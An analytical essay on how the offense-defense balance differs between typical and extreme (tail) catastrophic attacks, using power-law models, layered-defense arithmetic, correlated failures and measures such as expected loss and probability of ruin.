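# Typical-Case and Tail-Case Offense-Defense Balance for Catastrophic Attacks

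## What the offense-defense balance is, on average and at the extreme

The offense-defense balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with the resources a defender needs to prevent it. The idea comes from the study of war. Robert Jervis, a scholar of international relations, is usually credited with proposing it in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states are to fight. People who work on computer security, biological weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed it, mostly to ask which side tends to win. Anyone worried about catastrophe also needs to know whether a society that stops nearly all attacks is safe from the worst one, and a good average record does not settle that. A bank that blocks 999 of every 1,000 fraudulent transfers still fails if the one it misses empties its reserves.

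### A ratio of costs, for a stated goal

Critics complained that offense-defense theory had no agreed definition of its central term. In response, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has in place. If the ratio is above 1, the attacker has to outspend the defender and the contest is defense-dominant; if it is below 1, the contest is offense-dominant. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that an old rule of thumb puts the ratio near 3 for ground war, and that many people believe cyber conflict favors offense, though there is no consensus. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes the balance for computer networks as the comparative investment each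 side needs to win.

Victory at what, though? In the military version "taking territory" fills the gap, and even there it leaves a lot open. An essay of 2026 on the blog The Course Correct, *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, makes the point with invented countries. Countryland wants half of its mountainous neighbor, Nationplace, and would have to spend three times what Nationplace spends on holding that half. The ratio is 3:1. Now let Countryland want the whole country. Nationplace has a small population, which has to spread itself thin to defend everything, and the ratio drops to 1:1. With made-up sums, the smaller goal might cost 30 billion dollars against a defense of 10 billion, and the larger goal 50 billion against 50 billion. Neither army has acquired a new weapon in the meantime. Only the goal has changed. (The direction of the change is a feature of this example.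 In a country whose people would fight hardest for the last province, the ratio could rise with the attacker's ambition.)

So one set of technologies has several offense-defense balances, and improving one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. In the essay, Countryland then builds impenetrable walls along its borders, which make it much harder to invade. A third country, Stateground, has a secret stock of highly transmissible biological weapons, but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear. Countryland is now safer in nearly every conflict it is likely to face, but exposed to the one that could destroy it. The story is contrived, and the essay concedes that it fails if people still cross the border in large numbers, but it shows that whether walls favor defense depends on the kind of attack.

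The offense-defense balance varies mainly with the goal, but other conditions matter too. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe found in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks that growing investment by both sides favors offense when spending is low and defense when it is high. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, note that the same AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. People also mean different things by "balance". Lohn lists monetary expense, the extent of the damage, the power to coerce and inconvenience, and doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. That may be too pessimistic, because a cost ratio works well enough as long as whoever uses it states the goal. There is no reason to expect the same ratio for a cyberattack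 that breaks into one badly run hospital and one that shuts every hospital in the country for a month.

### The typical case and the tail case

The typical case is what happens in most attacks, measured by the share that defenders stop and the median loss. The tail case is what happens in the largest attacks, which are rare, measured by the probability of a loss above some very high level.

A typical cyberattack is a fraudulent email that a filter catches, or malicious software that locks one firm's files, which the firm then restores from a backup. A tail case is a program that spreads by itself through a flaw in widely used software and disables thousands of firms in a day. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, because one cause defeats many defenses at once. A typical terrorist attack is a small bomb that kills few people or nobody, while the tail case is September 11, 2001, when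 four hijacked aircraft killed nearly 3,000. For pandemics, the typical case is a contained outbreak, such as that of the respiratory disease SARS in 2003, which killed between 774 and 916 people, according to figures collected in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020). The tail case is the Antonine plague of 165 to 180, which killed some 7.5 million people, or 3.7% of everyone then alive. Both were natural epidemics, used here as stand-ins because there have been very few deliberate ones.

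Much writing on AI does not distinguish the typical case from the tail case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the balance shifts toward offense, harms become "more likely or more damaging". These are different changes, and a country might prepare for them quite differently. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the distinction more clearly for tests of AI systems. It argues that excellent average performance can conceal rare but severe failures, and that the mean is the wrong summary when losses have a long tail. Typical harm and tail harm can even move in opposite directions. In a model of financial markets in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), defensive AI that only detected trouble reduced ordinary harm to zero but multiplied harm in the tail by 2.7.

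### Heavy tails

The gap between the typical case and the tail case depends on how losses are distributed. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* contrasts human heights, which cluster around a typical value, with the populations of American towns, which don't. The tallest man on record was 272 centimeters tall and the shortest was 57, a ratio of 4.8. In the 2000 census, New York had 8 million people and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, a ratio of about 150,000. Knowing the typical height therefore gives a good estimate of almost any man's height, but knowing the typical town's population is almost no help in estimating New York's.

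For quantities of this second sort, the median and the mean differ greatly. If five attacks cost 1, 1, 2, 3 and 993 million dollars, the median is $2 million and the mean is $200 million, which is not close to any of the five costs. Without the largest attack, the mean falls to $1.75 million and the median to $1.5 million. Real epidemics show a similar gap. Cirillo and Taleb compiled data on 72 epidemics from 429 BC onward, each with more than 1,000 estimated deaths, and found a median of 76,000 deaths and a mean of 4.9 million. Their figures imply that the worst epidemic caused more than a third of all the deaths on the list.

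*The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* (Nair, Wierman and Zwart) describes heavy tails as extreme values "more common than expected". The formal comparison is with the exponential distribution, in which every equal step up in size cuts the chance of exceeding that size by the same fraction. Suppose one loss in ten exceeds 10 million dollars. If losses are exponential, one in a hundred exceeds 20 million, and only one in ten billion exceeds 100 million. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the most extreme losses are far more likely than under an exponential one.

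The best-known heavy-tailed shape is the power law. Above some smallest size $x_{\min}$, the chance that a loss $X$ is larger than $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-a}$$

The number $a$ is the tail exponent. Each time the size goes up tenfold, the chance of exceeding it falls by a factor of $10^a$. With $a = 1$, if one loss in ten exceeds 10 million dollars, then one in a hundred exceeds 100 million and one in a thousand exceeds a billion. A smaller $a$ means a heavier tail. The table applies Newman's formulas to several values of $a$, with the smallest loss set at 1.

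| Tail exponent $a$ | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of all damage from the worst 1% of events | Chance that a loss exceeds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 5% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 10% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 22% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 2.0 | infinite | approaches 100% as events accumulate | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | infinite | approaches 100% as events accumulate | 1 in 63 |

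From the top row to the bottom, the median loss rises from 1.3 to 3.2, while the chance of a thousandfold loss rises by a factor of about 16 million. Someone who tracked only the median would have trouble telling a mild world from a dangerous one.

Newman explains that when a distribution has an infinite mean, the average of any actual sample is still finite but never settles on a stable value. It stays modest for years until one enormous event raises it sharply, and the next sample gives a different average again. In practice, something always limits the loss. Cirillo and Taleb point out that no disease can kill more people than are alive, which was 7.7 billion in 2020. Such a cap makes the mean finite, but when $a$ is below 1, its value depends heavily on where the cap lies. Defenders can therefore work separately on reducing the number of attacks that get through and the size of the largest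 possible attack, and a small numerical model can show how differently the two affect the total loss.

### One convention for the tail exponent

From here on, "tail exponent" means $a$ as defined above, the exponent of the chance that an attack exceeds a given size. Risk analysts more often quote an exceedance probability for a period, such as the chance that at least one event in a year exceeds a given size. For very large sizes, the yearly probability falls with $x$ at the same exponent, because it is close to the chance for one attack multiplied by the number of attacks. For example, if 50 independent attacks happen in a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding some size, the exceedance probability for the year is about 4.9%, close to the 5% that multiplication gives.

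Many papers instead report the exponent of the density, the curve that describes how common losses of about size $x$ are. Adding up that curve over all larger sizes lowers the exponent by one, so the tail exponent is the density exponent minus 1. Newman gives a density exponent of 1.80 for the intensity of wars, measured by battle deaths relative to population, which becomes a tail exponent of 0.80. The density exponent for the populations of American cities is 2.30, which becomes a tail exponent of 1.30. Newman's threshold for an infinite mean, a density exponent of 2, becomes a tail exponent of 1.

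Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, instead uses a shape parameter ξ (xi), where $a = 1/\xi$, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Cirillo and Taleb estimate ξ at 1.62 for epidemic deaths, or $a$ at about 0.62, after transforming the data to account for the cap at world population. Their standard error for ξ is 0.52, which gives a range for $a$ of 0.47 to 0.91 within one standard error.

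Authors use α both for the exponent of the density, as in Newman, and for the exponent of the chance of exceedance, as in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020). An "α = 1.8" given without a definition might therefore describe losses with either an infinite or a finite mean.

Using a tail exponent also assumes a power law, and few real quantities follow one over their whole range. Usually the pattern holds only above some size that the analyst has to choose. Other curves may fit as well. The *Scientific comment* fits the epidemic record with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. A log-normal has a finite mean and no fixed tail exponent, but it is still heavy-tailed. With the fitted parameters, the mean is about 600 times the median. The choice of curve greatly affects estimates for events larger than any on record,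 but it matters much less for the claim that the median is a poor guide to the extreme.

### Why the distinction matters for AI

Optimists about AI tend to reason from defenders' average record. Attackers have gained from each new technology, but defenders have mostly kept up, and optimists expect the same with AI because defenders will have it too. Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* argues along these lines. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, agreed that how pessimistic to be about humanity's chances against a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with those of people, depends heavily on this question. Pessimists answer that one successful attack could be enough. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this point about biology in an August 2025 report. As the blog post *Asymmetries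 in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes it, attackers can fail repeatedly and try again, while one pathogen that slips through could set off a global catastrophe. Lohn records both intuitions about cyberattack, listing "attackers only need one success" among the arguments for offense and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" among those for defense. Optimists and pessimists could agree completely about the typical attack and still disagree about the danger, because the pessimists' claim concerns the tail.

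Evidence about the tail is harder to find than evidence about the average, and it comes in several kinds. Theory can show what follows from given assumptions, and whether to judge a defense by expected damage or by the chance of ruin, a loss from which a society cannot recover. Statistical records exist for terrorist attacks, cyber losses and epidemics. Other studies compare attackers who want money with attackers who want destruction, examine rare attacks that got through strong defenses, and trace how societies respond once an attack or an epidemic is under way. Experiments test what attackers can do with AI that they could not do before. Forecasts, scenarios and insurance prices quantify events that have not yet happened.

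## A model of attacks: stopping most of them versus capping the largest

Suppose a society faces 1,000 attacks over some period, and each one kills at least 10 people. Death tolls follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.4, so the chance that a given attack kills $x$ people or more is

$$P(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{x}{10}\right)^{-1.4}$$

The model's exponent comes from *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013), which puts the density exponent for terrorist attacks with ten or more deaths at 2.4 ± 0.1. The rest of the model is invented. It assumes that attacks are independent of one another and that neither attackers nor defenders learn.

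The mean of a power law is its smallest value times $a/(a-1)$, which is 35 deaths per attack here, so the 1,000 attacks kill 35,000 people in expectation. Each attack has a probability of $300^{-1.4}$, or about 1 in 2,900, of killing 3,000 or more people, roughly the toll of September 11. The chance that all 1,000 attacks stay below 3,000 deaths is $(1-0.00034)^{1000}$, or about 71%, so the chance that at least one reaches 3,000 is about 29%.

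The table shows what happens to both numbers under different defenses.

| Defense | Attacks that get through | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one attack with 3,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 35,000 | 29% |
| Stops 90% at random | 100 | 3,500 | 3% |
| Stops the weakest 90% | 100 | 18,000 | 29% |
| Stops 90%, and the rest become 7 times as deadly | 100 | 24,500 | 41% |
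| Stops 90%, and the rest become 10 times as deadly | 100 | 35,000 | 58% |
| Stops none, but caps each attack at 1,000 deaths | 1,000 | 31,000 | 0% |
| The same cap, failing one time in ten | 1,000 | 31,400 | 3% |

In the optimistic case, attacks are stopped at random. A hundred get through, each with the same 1 in 2,900 chance of killing 3,000 people, and both numbers fall about tenfold because an attack's chance of being stopped doesn't depend on how deadly it would be. As long as that holds, the share of attacks stopped is a good guide to the tail as well.

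If the surviving attacks become ten times as deadly, the smallest kills 100 people and the average kills 350, so expected deaths return to 35,000. But 3,000 deaths is now 30 times the minimum instead of 300 times, so the chance that a given attack reaches it is $30^{-1.4}$, or 0.86%, which is 25 times what it was. With a tenth as many attacks, the expected number of 3,000-death attacks rises by a factor of 2.5, and the chance of at least one goes from 29% to 58%. Making attacks ten times as deadly multiplies the expected number of huge attacks by $10^a$, where $a$ is the tail exponent, while stopping nine in ten divides it by 10. The net effect is an increase if $a$ is above 1 and a decrease if $a$ is below 1. The sevenfold row is perhaps more troubling, because expected deaths fall by 30% while the chance of a catastrophe rises by 12 percentage points.

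The cap does the reverse. To find the mean of a capped death toll, add up the chance of exceeding each size, but only as far as the cap:

$$10 + \int_{10}^{1000} \left(\frac{x}{10}\right)^{-1.4} dx \approx 31$$

The cap reduces expected deaths by only 11%, because fewer than two of the thousand attacks would have killed more than 1,000 people and the cap doesn't affect the others. No single attack can kill 3,000 people as long as the cap always holds. If it fails in one of every ten attacks that reach it, the chance that at least one attack kills that many is about 3%, the same as under random stopping, but expected deaths are nine times as high.

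These results depend on the heavy tail. If deaths above the minimum of 10 followed an exponential distribution with the same mean, the chance of a 3,000-death attack would be effectively zero, and a second measure would be unnecessary. The exact percentages are also uncertain. Within Clauset and Woodard's margin of error, an exponent of 1.3 raises the starting figure from 29% to 45%, and an exponent of 1.5 lowers it to 18%.

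### Defenses that stop mainly the weak

One reason the attacks that survive a defense can be deadlier than those it stopped is that defenses tend to stop the weaker ones. Police find careless plotters more easily than careful ones, and spam filters catch clumsy emails more easily than polished ones. In the extreme case, a defense stops the weakest 90% of attacks, which in the model are those that would have killed fewer than 52 people. The average surviving attack then kills 181 people, about five times the original average, although no individual attack has become deadlier. Expected deaths fall by roughly half, but the chance of a 3,000-death attack stays at 29% because the defense stops none of the attacks that large.

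Selection can therefore make a defense useless against the tail, but it cannot make the tail worse than it would be with no defense. The tail gets worse only if attackers adapt to the defense, for instance by pooling the money for ten small plots into one large one. A pessimist who relies on the 58% figure needs evidence of adaptation as well as selection.

Differences in skill produce the same pattern. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) contrasts organizations that face many low-skill attackers, such as companies with valuable data, with those that face a few highly skilled ones, such as militaries. Some face both. If 990 unskilled attackers each have a 10% chance of getting past any one layer of defense, and 10 skilled attackers each have a 70% chance, three layers let through an average of one unskilled attacker and 3.4 skilled ones. The defense stops 99.6% of all attackers, but skilled attackers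 make up 78% of those who succeed, compared with 1% of those who try. Two more layers would stop nearly all the remaining unskilled attackers but only about half of the remaining skilled ones, leaving an average of 1.7. The share of attackers stopped would rise only from 99.6% to 99.8%, and almost all of the remaining danger would come from skilled attackers.

### The leak formula

The step from one attack to a thousand used a formula that recurs throughout the literature on defense. If each try gets through with probability $p$, and $n$ tries are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

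$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A defense that intercepts 99.9% of attacks has $p = 0.001$. The probability that at least one attack gets through is 10% for 100 attacks, 63% for 1,000, and 99% for 5,000. To keep that probability down to 1% for 1,000 attacks, the defender needs an interception rate of 99.999%.

Missile defense planners have taken this arithmetic most seriously, because even one nuclear warhead getting through would be a catastrophe. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) judges a defense by the probability that no warhead gets through. A system with a 95% chance of destroying each warhead has only a 36% chance of stopping all 20 in an attack.

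The formula gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds but doesn't measure how much damage a success does, so pessimists who treat it as settling the matter are mistaken. Most cyberattacks that get through are only a nuisance. In the 1,000-attack model with no defense, every attack gets through, and there is still a 71% chance that none kills 3,000 people. The formula applies to the tail only if one success is enough for disaster, or if $p$ is already the chance that an attack causes a disaster, as it was in the calculation of the 29%.

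### When defenses fail together

The leak formula assumes that attempts are independent of one another, and the usual case for layered defense assumes the same of the layers. Common-mode failure undermines both assumptions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a simple example. If ten safety measures each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail at once in one case in 10 billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail at once 10% of the time, so they protect no better than one measure would.

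Wilkening's missile model includes failures that disable every shot at a warhead. The chance of destroying a warhead is the chance that no such failure occurs, multiplied by the chance that at least one of several interceptors then hits. A warhead that the radar never tracks, or misclassifies as a decoy, gets through no matter how many interceptors are available. If each interceptor hits 80% of the time and the defender fires four at each of 20 warheads, a defense with perfect tracking has a 97% chance of stopping all 20. If tracking fails for 5% of warheads, that chance drops to 35%, and firing ten interceptors at each warhead raises it only to 36%.

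That calculation still treats each warhead separately. Suppose instead that the radar is down 5% of the time, so tracking fails for all 20 warheads at once. On average, about one warhead gets through in both versions, but in the new one the defense stops all 20 warheads 92% of the time and none of them 5% of the time. The typical case has improved, but the tail case, in which every warhead gets through, has gone from practically impossible to a 1 in 20 chance.

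Similarity among attackers has the same double effect. In Lohn's 2019 model, it helps defenders because a defense that stops one copy of an attack tends to stop the rest. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) notes that worms and botnets, which repeat the same technique, typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. AI could change that by making each attempt different. Breaches would then become more likely, as the leak formula implies, but perhaps also less likely to happen together.

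In a classic test of whether separately written software fails independently, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-warning program without consulting each other, then ran every version on a million test cases. Individually, the programs were very reliable. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. One shared mistake was forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing may catch the mistakes peculiar to one program and leave the ones that many people make. If that is right, routine use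 removes independent failures but leaves shared ones, which is bad for tail-case defense.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI programmers. Forty-eight programs, written by agents from several companies in three programming languages, failed together on 429 cases, against 115 expected under independence. Majority voting in groups of three still reduced average failures per million cases from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. The same figures imply that groups of independent programs would have averaged less than one failure, so voting achieved about two-thirds of the reduction expected under independence.

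Defenders who rely on AI may share weaknesses even when they buy from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this happens more with more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Neither study tested AI as a defense against attack. Still, a bank that screens transactions with models from three companies probably has fewer than three independent layers of defense.

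### What happens as both sides spend more

AI reduces the resources needed for both attack and defense, so it matters what happens when both sides scale up together. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that growth favors offense first and defense later, a pattern they call OD-scaling.

Their cyber model concerns zero-days, flaws in software that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A system contains $N$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them and the defender finds and fixes $D$, each at random, so the attacker ends up with an expected

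$$A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

usable flaws. Say there are 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect to hold 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, the number rises to 25. At 90 each it is back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. While both search little, they mostly find different flaws, and the attacker benefits. As they search more, the defender starts to run out of flaws to miss. Ground invasion works similarly in their model. An attacker with surprise can concentrate on a thin stretch of border, but only so many troops fit on each stretch, and a rich enough defender fills them all.

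Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize this into four conditions that together guarantee the pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must win there. The defender must be able to cover every point with enough investment. If the defender invests less than that, the attacker must be able to find gaps. The attack as a whole must succeed to some degree if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it fails at every point. The second condition, saturation, is the hardest to meet. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets it, because interceptors would get in each other's way. If every missile faces one interceptor that hits 80% of the time, on average 2 of 10 missiles get through, or 20 of 100, so growth on both sides favors offense at every scale.

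Garfinkel and Dafoe measure success as an expected value, which in the zero-day model is the expected number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed. That number can fall sharply while the chance that the attacker holds at least one such flaw barely changes. When each side has found 50 of the 100 flaws, the expected number is 25 and the chance is practically 100%. When each has found 99, the expected number is about 1, but the chance is still 99%, because the attacker has almost certainly found the one flaw the defender missed. The chance reaches zero only when the defender finds the last flaw. If one flaw in widely used software is enough for a catastrophe, then the risk of catastrophe barely falls over almost all of the defensive half of the curve.

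The theory's formal framework allows other measures of success, so someone could define success as causing a catastrophe and redo the analysis. Complete saturation would favor defense on either measure, because attackers would have no usable flaws left. But the zero-day model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, and real software changes constantly. Garfinkel and Dafoe also left attacks with pathogens and various forms of terrorism to future work. Saturation seems hard to achieve against engineered diseases if defenders need a separate vaccine for each, and more plausible if filtered air stops most of them at once. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* also points out that the defensive half of the curve helps only those who invest, so a company that spends nothing on security stays vulnerable however good the tools become.

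### The optimist's reply

An optimist can accept every calculation so far and still argue that adding layers of defense that fail independently and limiting the damage from attacks that get through are both good ways to control the tail.

Adding layers of defense can sharply reduce the chance of a leak. If each of $k$ independent layers fails with probability $f$, a try gets past all of them with probability $f^k$, and the leak formula becomes $1-(1-f^k)^n$. Three layers that each fail 10% of the time give the 99.9% interception rate from before, with its 63% chance of a leak in 1,000 tries. Six layers cut that chance to 0.1%. If AI then lets attackers make a million tries instead of a thousand, three more layers bring the chance back to 0.1%. Lohn concludes in the 2025 paper that the defender can answer exponential growth in attacks with modest, linear growth in defenses.

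This holds only to the extent that the layers are independent. Lohn's 2019 paper allows for dependence by multiplying the failure probability by a constant factor for each added layer. If one layer's failure triples the chance that the next one fails, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts gets through six layers rises from 0.1% to 22%. That is still lower than the chance with three independent layers.

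Attackers who learn are a harder problem. If a layer stays broken for an attacker who has broken it once, the number of tries needed grows only in proportion to the number of layers, and the defender loses the exponential advantage. In the 2025 paper, Lohn restores it by giving the defender a chance to notice each failed attempt, expel the attacker and repair the damage. With 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, the probability that any of 100,000 attackers gets through is below 5%. Doubling the detection rate cuts that to about 1 in 100 million, but in Lohn's formula, halving it to 2.5% makes a breach practically certain. A defense like this can look excellent for years and then fail because of one modest change that affects every layer, such as a new way to hide from the monitoring software.

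Limiting damage may be more reliable, because it does not require the defender to win nearly every time. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg write the probability that a given danger ends humanity as the product of three chances: that it causes a catastrophe, that the catastrophe becomes global, and that a global catastrophe kills everyone. In the 1,000-attack model, prevention, which lowers the first chance, corresponds to stopping attacks, while response and resilience, which lower the second and third, work more like the cap. Halving any of the three chances halves the product, so a society that cannot prevent more attacks can still gain as much by responding better. The multiplication allows for dependence between the defences, since each chance is conditional on the previous defence having failed. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not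 model how measures interact, and they note that traffic restrictions in a pandemic might slow the research that produces a treatment.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives some support for shifting money toward response. In its model, the defender chooses a plan first and the attacker then chooses the best reply. When attacks were very cheap, the best plan put all of the additional investment into faster response and none into finding flaws. Compared with a plan that improved only the search for flaws, it cut the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, in the model's units. When attacks cost twice as much, the attacker had the same 58% chance of getting in under both approaches, so comparing the share of attacks stopped would not have distinguished them. Shortening compromises only partly caps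 the damage. It limits the damage from an intruder who needs weeks to steal files, but does much less against a worm that does its work in minutes. Determining whether real societies respond fast enough to provide a firmer cap requires empirical evidence beyond the model.

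## Expected damage or the chance of ruin: which measure to use

One defense can stop more attacks than another and still leave a society more exposed to disaster, so comparing them requires choosing what to measure. The table lists five candidates. In the formulas, $N$ is the number of attacks attempted in a year, $S$ is the number that succeed, $L$ is the year's total loss, and $M$ is the largest loss from a single event. The threshold $u$ is one the user picks, $r$ is the yearly probability of ruin, and $T$ is a number of years.

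| Measure | Formula | In words | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks stopped | $1 - S/N$ | Failed attacks as a fraction of all attempts | Managing a spam filter or fraud team that faces many small, similar attacks |
| Expected loss | $E[L] = \sum_i p_i L_i$ | Each possible loss times its probability, added up | Budgeting for losses that a society can absorb |
| Expected loss beyond a threshold | $E[\max(L-u,\,0)]$ | The average amount by which losses exceed $u$, counting zero for years below it | Pricing insurance against disasters, or sizing a relief fund |
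| Exceedance probability | $P(M > u)$ | The chance that at least one event in the year is larger than $u$ | Building to a standard, such as the height of a dike |
| Probability of ruin | $1-(1-r)^T$ | The chance of at least one ruinous event in $T$ years | Choosing between policies when one of them could end in a permanent loss |

Heavy tails make the two expected losses hard to estimate, even when the mean is finite. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) calculate in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that, with a tail exponent of about 1.13, it takes $10^{14}$ observations to estimate the mean as reliably as 30 do for a bell curve. An exceedance probability is much easier to estimate, because each event either passes the threshold or doesn't.

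An exceedance probability is simple, but it leaves out how far past the threshold events go. With the attack model's exponent of 1.4, events larger than a threshold $u$ average 3.5 times $u$, however high $u$ is. This excess doesn't matter if $u$ is the loss that ruins a society, because a loss three times as large can't ruin it further. Taleb and colleagues therefore overstate this problem when they call such probabilities "essentially useless" for managing risk.

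### Two worlds

Two hypothetical worlds each face 1,000 attempted attacks a year, and a successful attack normally costs $1 billion. World A stops 900 attacks, loses $100 billion a year and has no risk of ruin. World B stops 990 and loses $10 billion a year, but it also has a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that ruins it. That chance compounds to about 9.5% over a century by the leak formula.

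| Measure | World A | World B | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks stopped | 90% | 99% | B |
| Expected yearly loss, leaving ruin out | $100 billion | $10 billion | B |
| Expected yearly loss, with ruin valued at $10 trillion | $100 billion | $20 billion | B |
| Expected yearly loss, with ruin valued at $90 trillion | $100 billion | $100 billion | Tie |
| Expected yearly loss, with ruin valued at $8,000 trillion | $100 billion | $8,010 billion | A |
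| Expected yearly loss beyond $1 trillion, with ruin valued at $10 trillion | 0 | $9 billion | A |
| Chance of an event above $1 trillion in a year | 0 | 0.1% | A |
| Chance of ruin in a century | 0 | 9.5% | A |

Which world has the lower expected loss depends on the price assigned to ruin. The two are equal at a price of $90 trillion, which is less than the world economy produces in a year. The figure of $8,000 trillion is based on a suggestion in Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Economists infer the value of a life from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, and Weitzman puts it at very roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption. If the world consumes about $80 trillion a year, the lives of everyone alive are together worth $8,000 trillion. Weitzman thinks the value of civilization is presumably much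 higher, and tries a multiple of 1,000 as an example.

At World B's level of risk, the exact price put on human extinction hardly matters, since any serious valuation is above $90 trillion. It matters when the risk is smaller. If World B's yearly chance of ruin were 1 in 100,000, its expected loss would be $90 billion with the multiple of 100, slightly less than World A's, but $810 billion with the multiple of 1,000.

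Judging by the probability of ruin alone avoids having to put a value on ruin, but it ignores all lesser damage. World A would still rank above World B even if World A lost half its income every year and World B's risk of ruin were one in a billion.

### Avoiding ruin at any price

The strongest defense of putting ruin first comes from Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. A gambler can recover from losing a tenth of a fortune, but not from losing all of it, because there is nothing left to bet. A society that survives one tiny risk of ruin will find it just as reasonable to take the next, and if it keeps doing so, ruin becomes practically certain. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to 1% over a century and 63% over 10,000 years. World B's risk reaches 63% in 1,000 years.

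Their second argument is that harm that lasts forever is infinite, because they measure harm by adding it up over the time it lasts. It is still infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. Cost-benefit analysis then no longer works, and whoever proposes the risky action has to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

The principle covers only irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. Taleb and colleagues apply it to genetically modified crops but largely exempt nuclear energy, because they consider the damage from nuclear accidents more limited and better understood. By the same test, a truck bomb calls for ordinary risk management, while an engineered disease that spreads from person to person might call for precaution. *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, 2020) applied the principle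 to the new coronavirus on January 26, 2020. It urged governments to restrict travel early, on the grounds that the losses from doing so would be limited, whereas failing to act would eventually mean losing everything, if not in that outbreak then in a later one.

The compounding argument is sound as long as the yearly risk doesn't fall toward zero. Suppose World B's risk starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 2% every year as defenses improve. The chance that ruin ever happens is then just under 5%, no matter how long the world lasts. A society could reasonably accept some danger now to be safer later, but the principle as stated seems to forbid this.

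The argument from infinite cost is weaker. If every available option carries some chance of ruin, they all have infinite expected cost, and the calculation can't rank them. Even restricting a technology might carry such a chance, because it could leave a society without the defense it needs. Comparing probabilities of ruin still works in this case and doesn't require treating any cost as infinite.

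### The dismal theorem

Weitzman reached a similar conclusion using standard economics. Economists use a number called relative risk aversion to describe how much more an extra dollar is worth to poor people than to rich ones. If that number is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to 1% of its earlier level. Weitzman's theorem concerns the expected value of one extra unit of future consumption, and thus how much people should give up today to secure it.

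It needs three assumptions. First, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Second, nobody knows the spread of outcomes, so people have to estimate it from limited data and cannot rule out very large values beforehand. Third, nothing known in advance limits the damage.

Suppose growth in consumption follows a bell curve. If people know the curve's width, extreme collapses are so improbable that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. If they have to estimate the width, they must average over many possible bell curves, some of them very wide. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a power-law tail. As collapses get larger, their probability falls as a power of their size, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. The rise eventually outpaces the fall, so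 the expected value is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the expected value remains infinite.

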